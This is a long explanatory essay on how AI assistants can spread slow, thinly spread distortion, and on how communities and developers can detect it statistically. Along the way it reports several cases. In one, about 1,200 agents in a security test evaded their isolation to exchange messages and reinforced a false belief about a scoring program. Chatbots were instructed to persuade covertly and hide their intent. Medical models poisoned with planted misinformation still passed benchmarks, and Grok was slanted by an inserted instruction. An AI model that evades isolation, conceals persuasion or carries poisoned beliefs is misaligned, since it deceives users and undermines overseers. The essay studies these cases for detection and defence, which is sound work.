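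In the formal model, everyone estimates an unknown quantity and takes a new measurement in every round. People report their current beliefs, and how confident they are, to the AI system. The system combines these reports and sends back the result, which people use along with their own measurements to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. But each person mistakenly treats the system's answer as new information, although it already includes what that person reported earlier. Counting the same evidence twice inflates their confidence, which they then report to the system, and the system passes it on again.

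Let λ₁ be the system's trust in each user's report and λ₂ each user's trust in the system, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value and 0 means ignoring it. With N − 1 users, each trip around the loop multiplies confidence by (N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges to the truth if this product is 1 or less, and that the probability of reaching the truth is zero if it is greater than 1.

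When the product is 0.5, an observation comes back at half strength, then at a quarter, and so on. In total, it counts at most twice as much as it should, and new observations still matter. When the product is 1.5, the observation comes back stronger each time, and after ten trips it counts about 171 times as much as it should. Evidence from later winters has less time to grow, so whatever the beekeepers saw in the first one or two winters permanently determines what they believe.

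The condition is easy to meet if the system treats each user as a separate witness and adds up their confidence. Trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is then enough with 100 users, and about 0.032 with 1,000. If the system instead averaged the reports of 1,000 users, giving each a trust of 1/1,000, the product would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require users to trust the system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition doesn't hold automatically in large groups, because people give each voice less weight as the group grows. They also leave open how the loop interacts with fact-checking and with abilities that AI systems acquire without learning from people.

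In simulations illustrating the hypothesis, 100 people, each played by a small language model, repeatedly consulted an authority that was summarising their own opinions. On all four topics tested, including the effects of population decline, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The topics were largely matters of opinion, so the simulations show a loss of diversity more clearly than a drift away from the truth. Another limitation is that the simulated people received no new evidence.

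Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

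Among those concepts, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5, which is poor support for a general decline. The stronger evidence comes from the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Developers may have trained the new version on more recent human text, so a loop should make diversity fall faster after a switch. The trend turned downward at all three switches with usable data, but at one of them the result depended on the measure of diversity, and by one measure the trend turned slightly upward. Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users individually, controlling for time, language and other differences. All six versions of that analysis associated switches with lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the version using their preferred measure was not one of them (p = 0.07).

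Three switches on one website are weak evidence, and a new version differs from the old one in more than its training text. If it answers in a different style, people may immediately write to it differently, without any feedback through the training data. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occur. The measure also tracks what people write about, not whether they are right, so diversity would fall in the same way if users were giving up a mistaken idea. The data are compatible with lock-in but don't show that anyone became locked into a false belief.

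### False claims in a network of AI agents

It is hard to follow a claim through a real community from its first mention to its return as evidence, but researchers can record every step with AI agents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, wrote 540 claims about things that don't exist, such as a Xiaomi fitness band called Rowan. The claims came from eight fields, including commerce, science and the arts, and ranged from highly plausible to impossible. One impossible claim was about a paper that had supposedly identified the largest prime number.

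Each main test used six agents run by language models. One was a fabricator, instructed to promote the claim. The other five were "honest", meaning only that they were not told to favour it. All six could search a small simulated web that initially held genuine background pages and nothing about the invented item. The fabricator published an article there and sent its neighbours a message. In each of the next ten rounds, every agent searched for the claim, saw the top three results, read its neighbours' latest messages and consulted its own notes. It then accepted the claim, rejected it or said it was uncertain, and updated its notes. An honest agent that accepted the claim also published a supporting article, which the others could find in the next round.

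Yu and colleagues tested ten models, which accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the claims when asked about them directly, with no messages or search results. After ten rounds, the honest agents accepted between 33.7% (Claude Opus 5 in one type of network) and 96.0% (the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3). Larger models were not consistently more resistant. For most models, the final results were similar across three patterns of links between the agents. Averaged over four Qwen models, the agents accepted 97.8% of the highly plausible claims and 82.4% of the impossible ones. The false beliefs also affected later advice. When Yu and colleagues asked honest agents to recommend three items of the relevant kind, the nonexistent one appeared in 13.1% to 75.8% of the answers, depending on the model and on whether it searched again.

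In one trial, the false claim was that Amazon had an internal drone research division called Project Bindweed. In the first round, an honest agent noticed that only one source mentioned the name and said it was uncertain. In the second round, it found two articles about Bindweed, both written by agents in the trial. It accepted the claim and published a third article, which described the two as independent sources. In the trial about the fitness band, an agent asked for independent evidence, then changed its mind when its search returned three articles, one by the fabricator and two by other honest agents.

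Something similar has happened outside a designed experiment. In *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), Tomer Simon of Microsoft analyses an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation during a security test, found a way to exchange messages. Many of them came to believe, wrongly, that a scoring program would read their work records to check whether they had solved the task legitimately. They had got the idea from a document, and they confirmed it to one another although none of them had tested it. In Simon's words, "the agreement grew without the evidence growing". Some agents had begun to sign their messages cryptographically, which let others check who had made a statement but not whether it was true. Simon worked from published investigations, not the agents' full records, so he can't say how often they challenged a false claim instead of repeating it.

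### How much the loop contributed

The Bindweed trial suggests that republishing persuades the agents, but a further test by Yu and colleagues suggests that it usually isn't necessary. They repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and forbade honest agents to publish. Agents accepted 83.1% of the claims, compared with 84.4% when honest agents could publish. The researchers also tested the other channels one at a time. Agents accepted 85.0% of the claims with web search alone, 27.5% with messages alone and 6.6% with notes alone. In a separate test without any interaction, they accepted 88.1% when just one of ten search results was a fabricated article.

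This model therefore believed the first article it found, and later ones added little to the effect. The feedback loop existed but caused almost none of the damage. That may not hold for more cautious models. In both the fitness-band trial, which ran its agents on GPT-5.5, and the Bindweed trial, which used Claude Sonnet 5, an agent resisted one source but was persuaded by several. Yu and colleagues didn't test what happens when agents run by those models can't republish. Two individual trials are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that the loop would do most harm among readers careful enough to ask for a second source.

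The quality of the first article also seems to matter. Yu and colleagues had the small Qwen model play the fabricator against honest agents run by other models, on a sample of 100 claims. Claude Opus 5 agents accepted 10.0% of the claims. They had accepted 47.2% on the full set, with the same pattern of links but an Opus 5 fabricator. The smaller model presumably wrote less convincing articles.

Yu and colleagues tested whether a false belief outlives its source by withdrawing the fabricator halfway through the trial, leaving its articles and the agents' notes in place. Over the remaining rounds, acceptance changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. They tested only two small models. The result isn't surprising, since a single article could persuade such a model and several were still online. The test doesn't show whether the agents would have kept their belief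 if someone had deleted the articles, but it does show that silencing a source isn't enough to undo a false belief while the source's statements remain easy to find. If the beekeepers' assistant corrected its slant, the handbook would still recommend the newer treatment.

The researchers also tried four defences, again with the small Qwen model:

| Defence | Acceptance at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
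| Labels on the genuine background pages as official sources | 83.4% |
| A reminder to judge independently and assess information before relying on it | 79.7% |
| An article refuting the claim, added to the web after round 5 | 57.1% |
| A notice to every honest agent that the claim is false, sent after round 5 | 27.8% |

The labels probably did so little because the genuine pages didn't mention the invented item, so even an agent that trusted them completely found nothing in them against the claim. The two corrections worked much better, but they required somebody to know which claim was false and say so, and the beekeepers have nobody who can do that. Even the notice left more than a quarter of the agents convinced, and people may respond to corrections differently.

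### From agents to people

These experiments are fairly direct evidence about communities of AI agents, since agents with memories and web access already read one another's output. They also show that a loop can form even when only the original fabricator intends it. Honest agents republished the claim because they had accepted it, as a helpful beekeeper would.

The percentages don't carry over to people. Five honest agents run by the same model nearly always decided alike. With the small Qwen model, 84.4% of agents accepted the claim at the end, and in 81.7% of trials all five did. Human neighbours differ more, and one stubborn member can keep raising a doubt. People can also look beyond three search results, call the manufacturer or lose interest. Most would reject a paper about the largest prime if they remembered that there are infinitely many primes. But a busy person may check less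 than an agent instructed to search in every round.

The invented items also differ from the beekeepers' problem. The beekeepers should be harder to fool, because the older treatment has real studies in its favour and decades of use behind it, whereas no page on the simulated web contradicted the invented claims until the researchers added one. But an agent that looks for Project Bindweed can notice that Amazon has never mentioned it, while a beekeeper who looks up the newer treatment will find a real product that works and real studies that favour it.

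An experiment with people would have to let them search, talk and publish for several weeks. It would also need a comparison group whose posts never appeared in anyone's search results. The difference between the two groups would measure how much the loop adds to the source's own influence.

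## Why slow and thinly spread distortion is hard to detect

Nobody can tell the beekeepers in advance that their assistant favours the newer treatment, so they have to find out from its answers. This is hard because the distortion is slow and thinly spread.

Distortion is slow when little of it happens at any one time. Each answer may be only slightly slanted, or only a few answers may be slanted at all. The consequences may also appear late, as when a member treats hives in August and counts the surviving colonies in March. Distortion is thinly spread when it is scattered over so many topics and readers that no single person sees much of it. Once members repeat it, many of the copies no longer name the assistant as the source.

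Distortion can be slow without being distributed, and the reverse. If a hundred beekeeping clubs copy a misprinted dose into their handbooks, the error is distributed but not slow, because bees die within days and somebody checks the label. If an adviser nudges one client toward a product for ten years, the distortion is slow but not distributed, and the client could discover it by rereading the letters together. To detect slow distortion, a community has to examine more answers, and when the distortion is also distributed, its members first have to pool the answers they received.

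A distortion can be slow and thinly spread without anyone planning it. An assistant with a latent bias toward new products will show it a little at a time, whenever the subject comes up. Because the assistant serves every member on every topic, the bias is thinly spread from the first day. The effects of a treatment don't show until winter, months later, whether or not anyone intends the delay. And since developers fix the mistakes that users report, the distortions that remain after several years will mostly be faint and scattered. So the difficulty of finding a distortion is weak evidence that somebody hid it.

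### How many answers a community must check

Suppose the assistant ordinarily gets 2% of its answers wrong, and a distortion then raises the figure to 2.5%. To notice the rise, the beekeepers can check a random sample of answers from before and after it and compare the error rates. They want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of noticing the change if it is real. The usual formula gives the number of answers they need from each period:

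n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.025, n is about 13,800. A beekeeper who checked one answer a day would need 38 years for each period. One who checked 500 answers from each period would expect to find 10 errors before the change and 12 or 13 after it, and would have about an 8% chance of a statistically significant result, barely above the 5% chance when nothing has changed.

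The direction of the errors gives more information. Suppose ordinary errors favour each treatment equally often, with 1% of answers wrongly favouring the newer one and 1% the old one. If all the extra errors favour the newer treatment, errors in its favour rise to 1.5% of answers, or 60% of all errors. To distinguish 60% from an even split with the same reliability, the beekeepers need about 194 errors, which means checking about 7,800 answers. They also need no sample from before the change, so the total falls from 27,600 answers to 7,800.

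| Rise in the error rate | Checks needed from each period to see the rise | Checks needed in total to see the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,100 | 720 |
| 1 point | 3,800 | 2,300 |
| 0.5 points | 13,800 | 7,800 |
| 0.25 points | 52,200 | 28,200 |

Either test needs nearly four times as much data if the distortion is halved. The direction test also assumes that ordinary errors are balanced. If the assistant already leaned toward the newer treatment, the test would detect that lean but wouldn't show when it began.

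A thousand beekeepers who pool their checks can detect distortion that one beekeeper can't. If each checks 14 answers from each period, they have 14,000 from each, and eight checks per member are enough for the direction test. They have to choose the answers at random and report the correct ones as well as the wrong ones. An association that collects only complaints can't tell a rise in errors from a rise in use.

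Knowing where to look saves even more work. If the distortion affects only questions about the choice of treatment, and those make up a tenth of all questions, then a rise of 0.5 points overall is a rise of 5 points among them, from 2% to 7%. About 270 checks from each period are enough to detect it. An association that suspected the distortion was in one of ten topics, but didn't know which, could test all ten with about 4,500 checks per period, even with a stricter standard to allow for testing ten times. But if the distortion is spread evenly over the ten topics, the rise is 0.5 points in each, so sorting by topic doesn't help. The association then needs 13,800 checks per period again, roughly fifty times as many as for one known topic.

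### Monitoring answers as they arrive

Members would rather not wait years before comparing two periods, but testing repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If they tested fresh answers every month at the 5% level, they would have about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

The standard solution is the CUSUM, or cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s for industrial quality control. It is a running score that rises when an observation fits the changed state better than the normal one and falls when it doesn't. The score never drops below zero, so a long good record can't offset later errors. For the beekeepers, each wrong answer adds ln(0.025/0.02), or 0.223, and each right answer subtracts 0.005. While the error rate stays at 2%, the score tends to fall by 0.55 per thousand checks and keeps returning to zero. At 2.5%, it tends to rise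 by 0.59 per thousand and eventually crosses a threshold the association has set.

*Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) recounts Moustakides's 1986 proof that CUSUM is exactly optimal for a standard version of the problem. No other method with the same average interval between false alarms has a shorter worst-case detection delay. The proof assumes that the error rates before and after the change are known, which in practice they won't be.

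When false alarms are very rare, the average wait has a simple form:

wait ≈ ln(checks between false alarms) / (information per check)

The information per check is how much one check raises the score, on average, after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which is about detecting when a language model starts making things up, explains the formula in terms of accumulated evidence. The longer the interval a user wants between false alarms, the more evidence the detector must collect before it stops. Each token, a word or piece of a word, supplies about 3.5 units of information there, so the theoretical minimum wait is only 1.3 tokens if one false alarm per hundred tokens is acceptable. A checked answer about beekeeping supplies 0.0006 units, about six thousand times less.

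If the beekeepers accept one false alarm per 100,000 checks, the formula gives a wait of about 19,500 checks before the alarm. If half as many answers per thousand are distorted, each check provides about a quarter as much information, and the wait grows to about 75,000 checks. Because the wait nearly quadruples while the rate of distorted answers only halves, the number of distorted answers checked before the alarm rises from about 97 to 188.

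The simple formula greatly exaggerates how many more answers the smaller distortion gets through, because it holds only in the limit of extremely rare false alarms and the signal here is so faint. A closer approximation, which treats the score as a continuous random walk, gives waits of about 5,300 checks for the larger distortion and 12,900 for the smaller. At 14,000 checks a year, that is about four and a half months and eleven months. The checked answers would include 26 distorted ones for the larger distortion and 32 for the smaller. If members check one answer in twenty, about 530 distorted answers will have reached readers in the first case and 650 in the second.

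Recording the direction of errors helps here too. If the score rises only for errors that favour the newer treatment, detecting the larger distortion takes about 3,300 checks instead of about 5,300.

All these figures assume that the change is abrupt. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) illustrates this with a simulated series that changes after 200 observations, where CUSUM raises the alarm at observation 212. A distortion that grows over several years starts well below the level the score was set up to detect, so its early part goes almost undetected.

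### When a faint distortion does little harm

Distorting more answers doesn't necessarily cause more harm. Independent evidence limits how wrong the beekeepers can become, and it counters weak distortion more easily than strong distortion.

In the averaging model used earlier, members give independent evidence three times as much weight as the assistant, so an assistant that exaggerates the newer treatment's advantage by 2 points leaves them wrong by half a point. If it slants half as many answers, the average exaggeration falls to 1 point and their error falls to a quarter of a point. But detection then takes 2.4 to 4 times as long, so the error lasts longer. If total damage is measured as the size of the error multiplied by its duration, the weaker distortion does 1.2 to 2 times as much damage.

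But a false belief doesn't harm members until it changes what they do. Suppose the newer treatment's higher price is worth paying only if it improves survival by at least 0.4 points. Members who overestimate the gain by half a point will buy it, and members who overestimate it by a quarter of a point will not. The weaker distortion then does them no harm, even if nobody ever finds it. If the price is worth paying for a gain of 0.2 points, members buy the newer treatment in both cases, and the weaker distortion does more harm because it lasts longer.

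The model by Weatherall and colleagues has a similar threshold. In one setting, the propagandist's surplus of about sixteen failures a round outweighed the scientists' ten successes. With half as many misleading studies, the surplus would have been only about eight, and the policy maker would have slowly reached the right answer without ever suspecting the propagandist.

A faint distortion does more harm than a strong one when it is still large enough to change decisions, its harm accumulates for as long as it lasts, and members have little other evidence. It does less harm when it is too weak to change what anyone does, or when independent evidence outweighs it. A distortion that was too weak to matter in the first year may matter in the fifth if members have stopped keeping colony records.

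This gives the association a way to decide how much checking is enough. It doesn't have to find every slant, only those that would change its members' decisions, and it needs to find them before they do much harm. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in the error rate would take about 33,000 checks to detect, or more than two years at 14,000 a year, and the developer may well have replaced the assistant by then. Spending more to find a slant that small makes sense only if it could affect a decision.

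### What readers notice

The calculations treat a checked answer as one whose distortion the checker recognises. Experiments with hidden advertising suggest that ordinary readers seldom do.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports an experiment in which Princeton researchers had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Among participants who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, close to the 20% expected by chance. The figure was 26.8% when a chatbot only showed the sponsored books first, and 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose them. The 40.7% share reported earlier comes from the version in which the chatbot also had to hide its intent.

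Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the chatbot had promoted. Each person's score was the percentage of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The average was 17.9% with open persuasion and 9.5% with concealed persuasion. Scores were low mainly because few participants noticed any bias, only 22.3% with open persuasion and 14.6% with concealed persuasion. Those who did usually named the right books, with an accuracy of 80.1% and 68.0% respectively. The "Sponsored" label and an advance warning raised the average score only to 35.1%.

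Hiding the persuasion cut the chatbot's influence by about half, from 41 to 21 points above the 20% expected by chance. The detection score also fell by nearly half, so in this experiment the persuasion became harder to notice roughly in proportion to how much weaker it became. That fits the idea of a trade-off, but the result comes from a single shopping session of about eleven minutes and doesn't show how people's ability to notice persuasion changes with repeated use.

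The chatbot's wording differed measurably when it promoted a book. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer than those of other books when the chatbot persuaded openly, 29 words longer when it concealed the persuasion, and almost the same length when it had no instruction to persuade. The wording most strongly associated with a sponsored choice was caution about the alternatives, followed by flat descriptions of them. A shopper could not have learned much from one recommendation, but somebody with several hundred could have seen the pattern. The beekeepers would find such a pattern harder to interpret. The researchers knew that any consistent difference came from the promotion, since they had assigned sponsorship at random, but an honest assistant might write more about the newer treatment because there is more to explain.

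In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product advertisements into its answers, and 179 people used it for tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. One group saw no advertisements, one saw them unlabelled, and one saw them with a "Sponsored" link beneath the answer. Conversations with advertisements contained 7.87 of them on average. Between 67% and 88% of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". About half of those shown the link said they hadn't noticed it.

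Participants found answers with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. Each combination of language model and version had only about 30 participants, so the exact ratings matter less than the fact that the advertisements didn't lower them. The chatbot inserted an advertisement into every answer where one was remotely relevant. Tang and colleagues point out that people may find it even harder to spot advertisements in commercial chatbots that include them less often. A slant in one answer out of two hundred, as in the beekeepers' case, would be rarer still.

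Detecting a rise in distortion takes many more checks when checkers miss some of the distorted answers. If they recognise only half, a rise of 0.5 points looks like one of 0.25, and the number of checks needed from each period increases from 13,800 to 52,200. If they recognise one in seven, about the share of participants who noticed the concealed promotion, the number needed is roughly 600,000. People who have agreed to check an answer against other sources should do much better than shoppers who suspected nothing, but these experiments don't measure how much better.

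### What developers and standard tests notice

A developer can collect answers more easily than the beekeepers can. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. An AI system rated each conversation on several scales, including its potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. With about 750,000 answers from each of two periods, the comparison described above could detect a rise in the error rate of about 0.06 percentage points.

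The analysis rated 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort beliefs. This category covers confirming delusions and inventing information. Usually the assistant agreed too readily with what the user already believed, and outright fabrication was uncommon. Anthropic's summary of the research puts conversations with mild potential at about one in 60. These figures measure risk, not confirmed harm. The paper found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and describes its estimates of such cases as a likely lower limit, since many people would never mention it.

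Such low rates suggest that conspicuous distortion is rare, but they are much weaker evidence that a faint slant is rare, because each rating covered a single conversation. An answer that was accurate throughout but gave the old treatment half a sentence would probably have passed as sound, and only a comparison of many answers would reveal the preference. Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against human judgements and found that more than 95% were within one level on a four-level scale. "None" and "mild" are one level apart, so this result is little evidence that the ratings can separate a slightly slanted answer from a sound one. Anthropic acknowledges a related gap in its safeguards, which work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

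User ratings wouldn't solve the detection problem. In a separate sample of conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. So did conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Approval was below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice and the conversation showed signs, often expressions of regret, that the action went against their values. People can report a harm once they recognise it, but someone who has come to believe something false thinks the answer was helpful.

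The same sample contained more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, and the share with moderate or severe potential rose gradually over that period. Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish why. New models came out during the rise, but the people giving feedback may also have changed, or become more willing to discuss personal problems. Even with enough data to see a trend, a developer may not be able to tell whether the assistant became worse.

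Before releasing a model, developers usually test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared medical models whose training data contained planted misinformation with models trained on clean data. The corrupted models were more likely to repeat medical errors but did just as well on the benchmarks routinely used for medical models. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that describes the study, harmful responses rose by 4.8%.

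*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* also found that models trained on corrupted examples scored similarly to cleanly trained ones on three sets of medical questions. On one set, however, a model corrupted on vaccines scored 69.9% against 73.6% for its clean counterpart, a gap too large to attribute to chance. On a different set, another corrupted model slightly outscored its clean counterpart. A developer who saw a drop of a few points would have no reason to connect it with vaccines specifically.

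A benchmark misses this kind of harm, as the beekeepers' 200 checked answers did, because the damage lies outside the questions it contains.

Alber and colleagues had more success when they compared the models' output with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts such as drugs and diseases. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Such a screen could still produce mostly false alarms where distortion is rare. If 50 of 10,000 answers were distorted and the screen wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones, it would give about 46 correct warnings and 500 false ones. Checking answers against established facts also can't detect a distortion that contradicts none of them, such as a slight preference for one of two good mite treatments.

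### Reviewers who learned from the source

The knowledge graph's entries did not come from the models it was used to check, but the beekeepers may lose this kind of independence over time. If most members of the association learn about mites from the assistant, the people who check its answers will have learned from it too. If half of these checkers share its preference for the newer treatment, that half will pass the slanted answers as correct, and the association will again need 52,200 checks from each period instead of 13,800. If all of them share the preference, doing more checks will not reveal the slant.

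The mistake can even reverse the result. Reviewers who believe the newer treatment is better will mark an answer wrong if it says the two treatments are equally good. If the developer then corrected the slant, the assistant's recorded error rate would rise, and the association might ask for the old version back.

Nobody seems to have measured this effect in reviewers directly. The closest evidence is the medical experiment described earlier, in which volunteers kept making an AI system's error after it stopped giving recommendations. The experiment makes a shared blind spot plausible, but the volunteers weren't judging the system's answers, and experienced reviewers with their own sources may stay more independent.

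A baseline can also move even if reviewers' beliefs stay the same. Suppose the error rate rises by 0.1 points a year for five years, from 2% to 2.5%, and the association compares the assistant each year with the year before. It would need about 315,000 checks a year to notice any one of these increases. If it compared the fifth year with the original record, 13,800 checks from each would be enough. The original record has to contain the answers themselves, because reviewers whose standards have changed need to judge both sets again without knowing which is which.

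An old record has its own drawback, because the right answers change. Mites may become resistant to a treatment that worked five years earlier, so an assistant's switch to a newer one may reflect current evidence. Comparing its answers with the old record will show that they changed, but the beekeepers need evidence from outside the assistant to tell whether the change was a distortion.

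## How real cases were found and traced to their origin

Wikipedia's editors can see every past version of every article and which account made each change. Even so, three language editions carried serious distortions for seven years or more. A lone deceiver caused the distortions in one edition, a well-meaning teenager caused those in another, and a group of administrators caused those in the third.

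### An invented silver mine

Yifan, a Chinese fantasy novelist, was looking for ideas on Chinese Wikipedia when he read about the great silver mine of Kashin, where 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen had supposedly worked. Kashin is a real Russian town, but the mine never existed. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* describes how he became suspicious when he tried to find out more. Russian Wikipedia had only shorter articles on the same events, or none at all, and a footnote about medieval mining led to a paper on automated mining in the 21st century.

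The author, a contributor known as Zhemao, began inventing history in 2010 with stories about a corrupt Chinese official, and turned to Russia in 2012. By the time Yifan published his findings in June 2022, she had created 206 articles and contributed to hundreds more. Another editor had given her an award a few months earlier. She claimed on her profile to have a degree in Russian history, and she ran at least four accounts, using each to make the others seem credible. Other editors checked that her articles had references, but seldom checked whether the obscure ones supported the text.

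Chinese Wikipedia has well over a million articles, and Zhemao wrote fewer than one in 5,000 of them. An editor checking articles at random would have needed to read about 15,000 for a 95% chance of finding one of hers. Yifan needed far fewer because the false articles were linked. In her apology, Zhemao explained that she had written most of them to fill gaps left by the first few, and each addition gave a curious reader another chance to notice something wrong. A slight preference for one mite treatment doesn't need other false articles to support it, so it would give readers fewer chances to notice.

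Editors banned her accounts, deleted most of the articles within weeks and reversed her changes to others. They kept a few entries that other people had improved, and warned that related false information might have spread to other platforms. The mixture of fact and fiction misled even people who knew about the hoax. Sixth Tone at first assumed the town of Kashin was fictional, and corrected this after reading a Russian news site through Google Translate.

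### An encyclopedia in the wrong language

Scots is a close relative of English, spoken in Scotland and parts of Ulster. According to the Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020), an American teenager who couldn't speak Scots wrote about 20,000 articles for Scots Wikipedia out of enthusiasm for the language. The technology site Verdict explains that the teenager translated individual words, not always correctly, and kept English grammar and sentence structure.

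Accounts differ on when the edits began. The Scots Language Centre says the editor started around 2008 at age 12 and was 19 in 2020, but someone aged 19 in 2020 would have been 12 in about 2013. Verdict gives 2013 as the starting year.

People noticed problems with Scots Wikipedia long before anyone explained them. In 2014 a journalist at *Slate* compared its language to a transcript of English in a Scottish accent, and reported that a Wikipedia editor had once proposed closing the site because they thought it was a joke. The Scots Language Centre says that some Scots speakers had been raising concerns for years, but few of them edited the site. *News and notes* (2020), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, *The Signpost*, argues that the text looked Scots enough to satisfy editors who didn't know the language, and that one or two active native speakers could have raised the alarm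 much earlier.

In August 2020, a Reddit user called Ultach looked up who had written the articles. In a post quoted in Greg's newsletter, he told readers to open the edit history of almost any page, where they would usually find the same person. He attributed more than a third of the site's content to that editor. Readers could already see that many articles were bad, but the edit histories gave them a single explanation and a list of pages to repair.

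More than 100 people offered to help rewrite the articles. The Scots Language Centre's *Anent the Scots Wikipedia an Sunday’s editathon* reports that Ultach's post prompted its author to start organising group editing sessions. Editors also deleted many of the pages, and the site shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021.

### A captured edition

From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators on Croatian Wikipedia, who were responsible for correcting distortions, gave articles on history and politics a far-right slant. Among other things, they played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as an ally of Nazi Germany during the Second World War. They reversed the changes of editors who objected and blocked many of those editors from the site.

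Croatian newspapers reported on this slant in 2013, and the education minister advised pupils and students not to use the site. But the administrators controlled who could edit, which made it hard for opponents to outvote them. The group stayed in control for about seven more years, until Wikipedia's wider volunteer community banned a leading administrator in late 2020 and others lost their powers. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published an outside expert's assessment confirming that the group had intentionally distorted the content.

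In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2024), Kharazian, Starbird and Hill compared Croatian Wikipedia with the Serbian edition, which was similar in size and age and faced similar pressures but largely escaped capture. They interviewed editors and concluded that the Croatian edition was an attractive target, had been slow to open positions of authority to newcomers, and relied more on personal relationships than on formal rules. Interviews about two communities can't prove which of these factors mattered most, but the comparison makes it less likely that nationalist pressure alone was the cause.

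In all three cases, the people who noticed the errors had evidence from outside the corrupted source. Yifan compared the Chinese articles with Russian ones, Scots speakers knew their own language, and Croatian readers knew their country's history from other sources. These are only the cases that somebody found, so they can't show how many similar ones remain undiscovered.

The articles alone were weak evidence of intent. Zhemao wrote about Russian history without being fluent in Russian, and the teenager wrote in Scots without speaking it, so ignorance could have explained many of the errors in both cases. Zhemao's false credentials and extra accounts showed that she was deceiving people, but the teenager had used neither to win trust. In Croatia, the best evidence of intent was how the administrators treated editors who disagreed with them. A beekeeper who sees only the assistant's answers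 has no comparable evidence of intent.

### Two slants in Grok

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the assistant that xAI built into the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours. xAI announced the next day that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company could trace the slant so quickly because it controlled the instructions. It didn't publicly name the person or explain the motive.

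This was a crude distortion. If the new instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, users would have had no baseball posts to alert them, and many might have assumed the answers were Grok's usual view of the subject.

After the episode, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions, which let outsiders look for subtler bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues, whose network model described how edited posts can shift a community's opinion, also audited X's "Explain this post" feature. A user who taps it gets three short claims from Grok as context for another user's post. The researchers rebuilt the feature from its published instructions and had Grok explain 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, five times each. Another language model then classified each of the resulting 1,170 claims as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

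Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. Of its claims about pro-life posts, most supported the post and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated measurements of the same posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated that Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

That gap alone wouldn't prove a slant, because the pro-life posts might have contained more claims that the available evidence supported, or they might have been easier to expand on. The researchers therefore looked for a cause in the feature's four guidelines about what makes a good response. They reran the audit four times on the same posts, leaving out a different guideline each time.

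Only one guideline made a significant difference to the slant. It was an instruction for Grok to provide "truthful and based insights" and, as worded in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation*, to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". Including it widened the gap in support by about 20 points. Without it, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Every version of the test used the same 78 posts, so differences between posts can't explain the change.

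The other guidelines also affected Grok's answers, but less one-sidedly. An instruction to include only context and background increased the number of neutral claims, while one to bring in relevant scientific studies reduced it. An auditor who looked only for changes in the answers would therefore have suspected several guidelines.

The audit used a reconstruction of the feature, posts from 2016 and a single topic, so it doesn't show how Grok treats other subjects or how often X's users saw the slant. It also doesn't establish what anyone at X intended, since the guideline doesn't mention abortion. Its author may have wanted this effect, or may have meant only to make Grok more sceptical and never tested it on abortion. The experiment does show that removing one sentence removed most of the slant, which is enough to repair it even if nobody learns why the sentence was there.

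### Web pages written for AI systems

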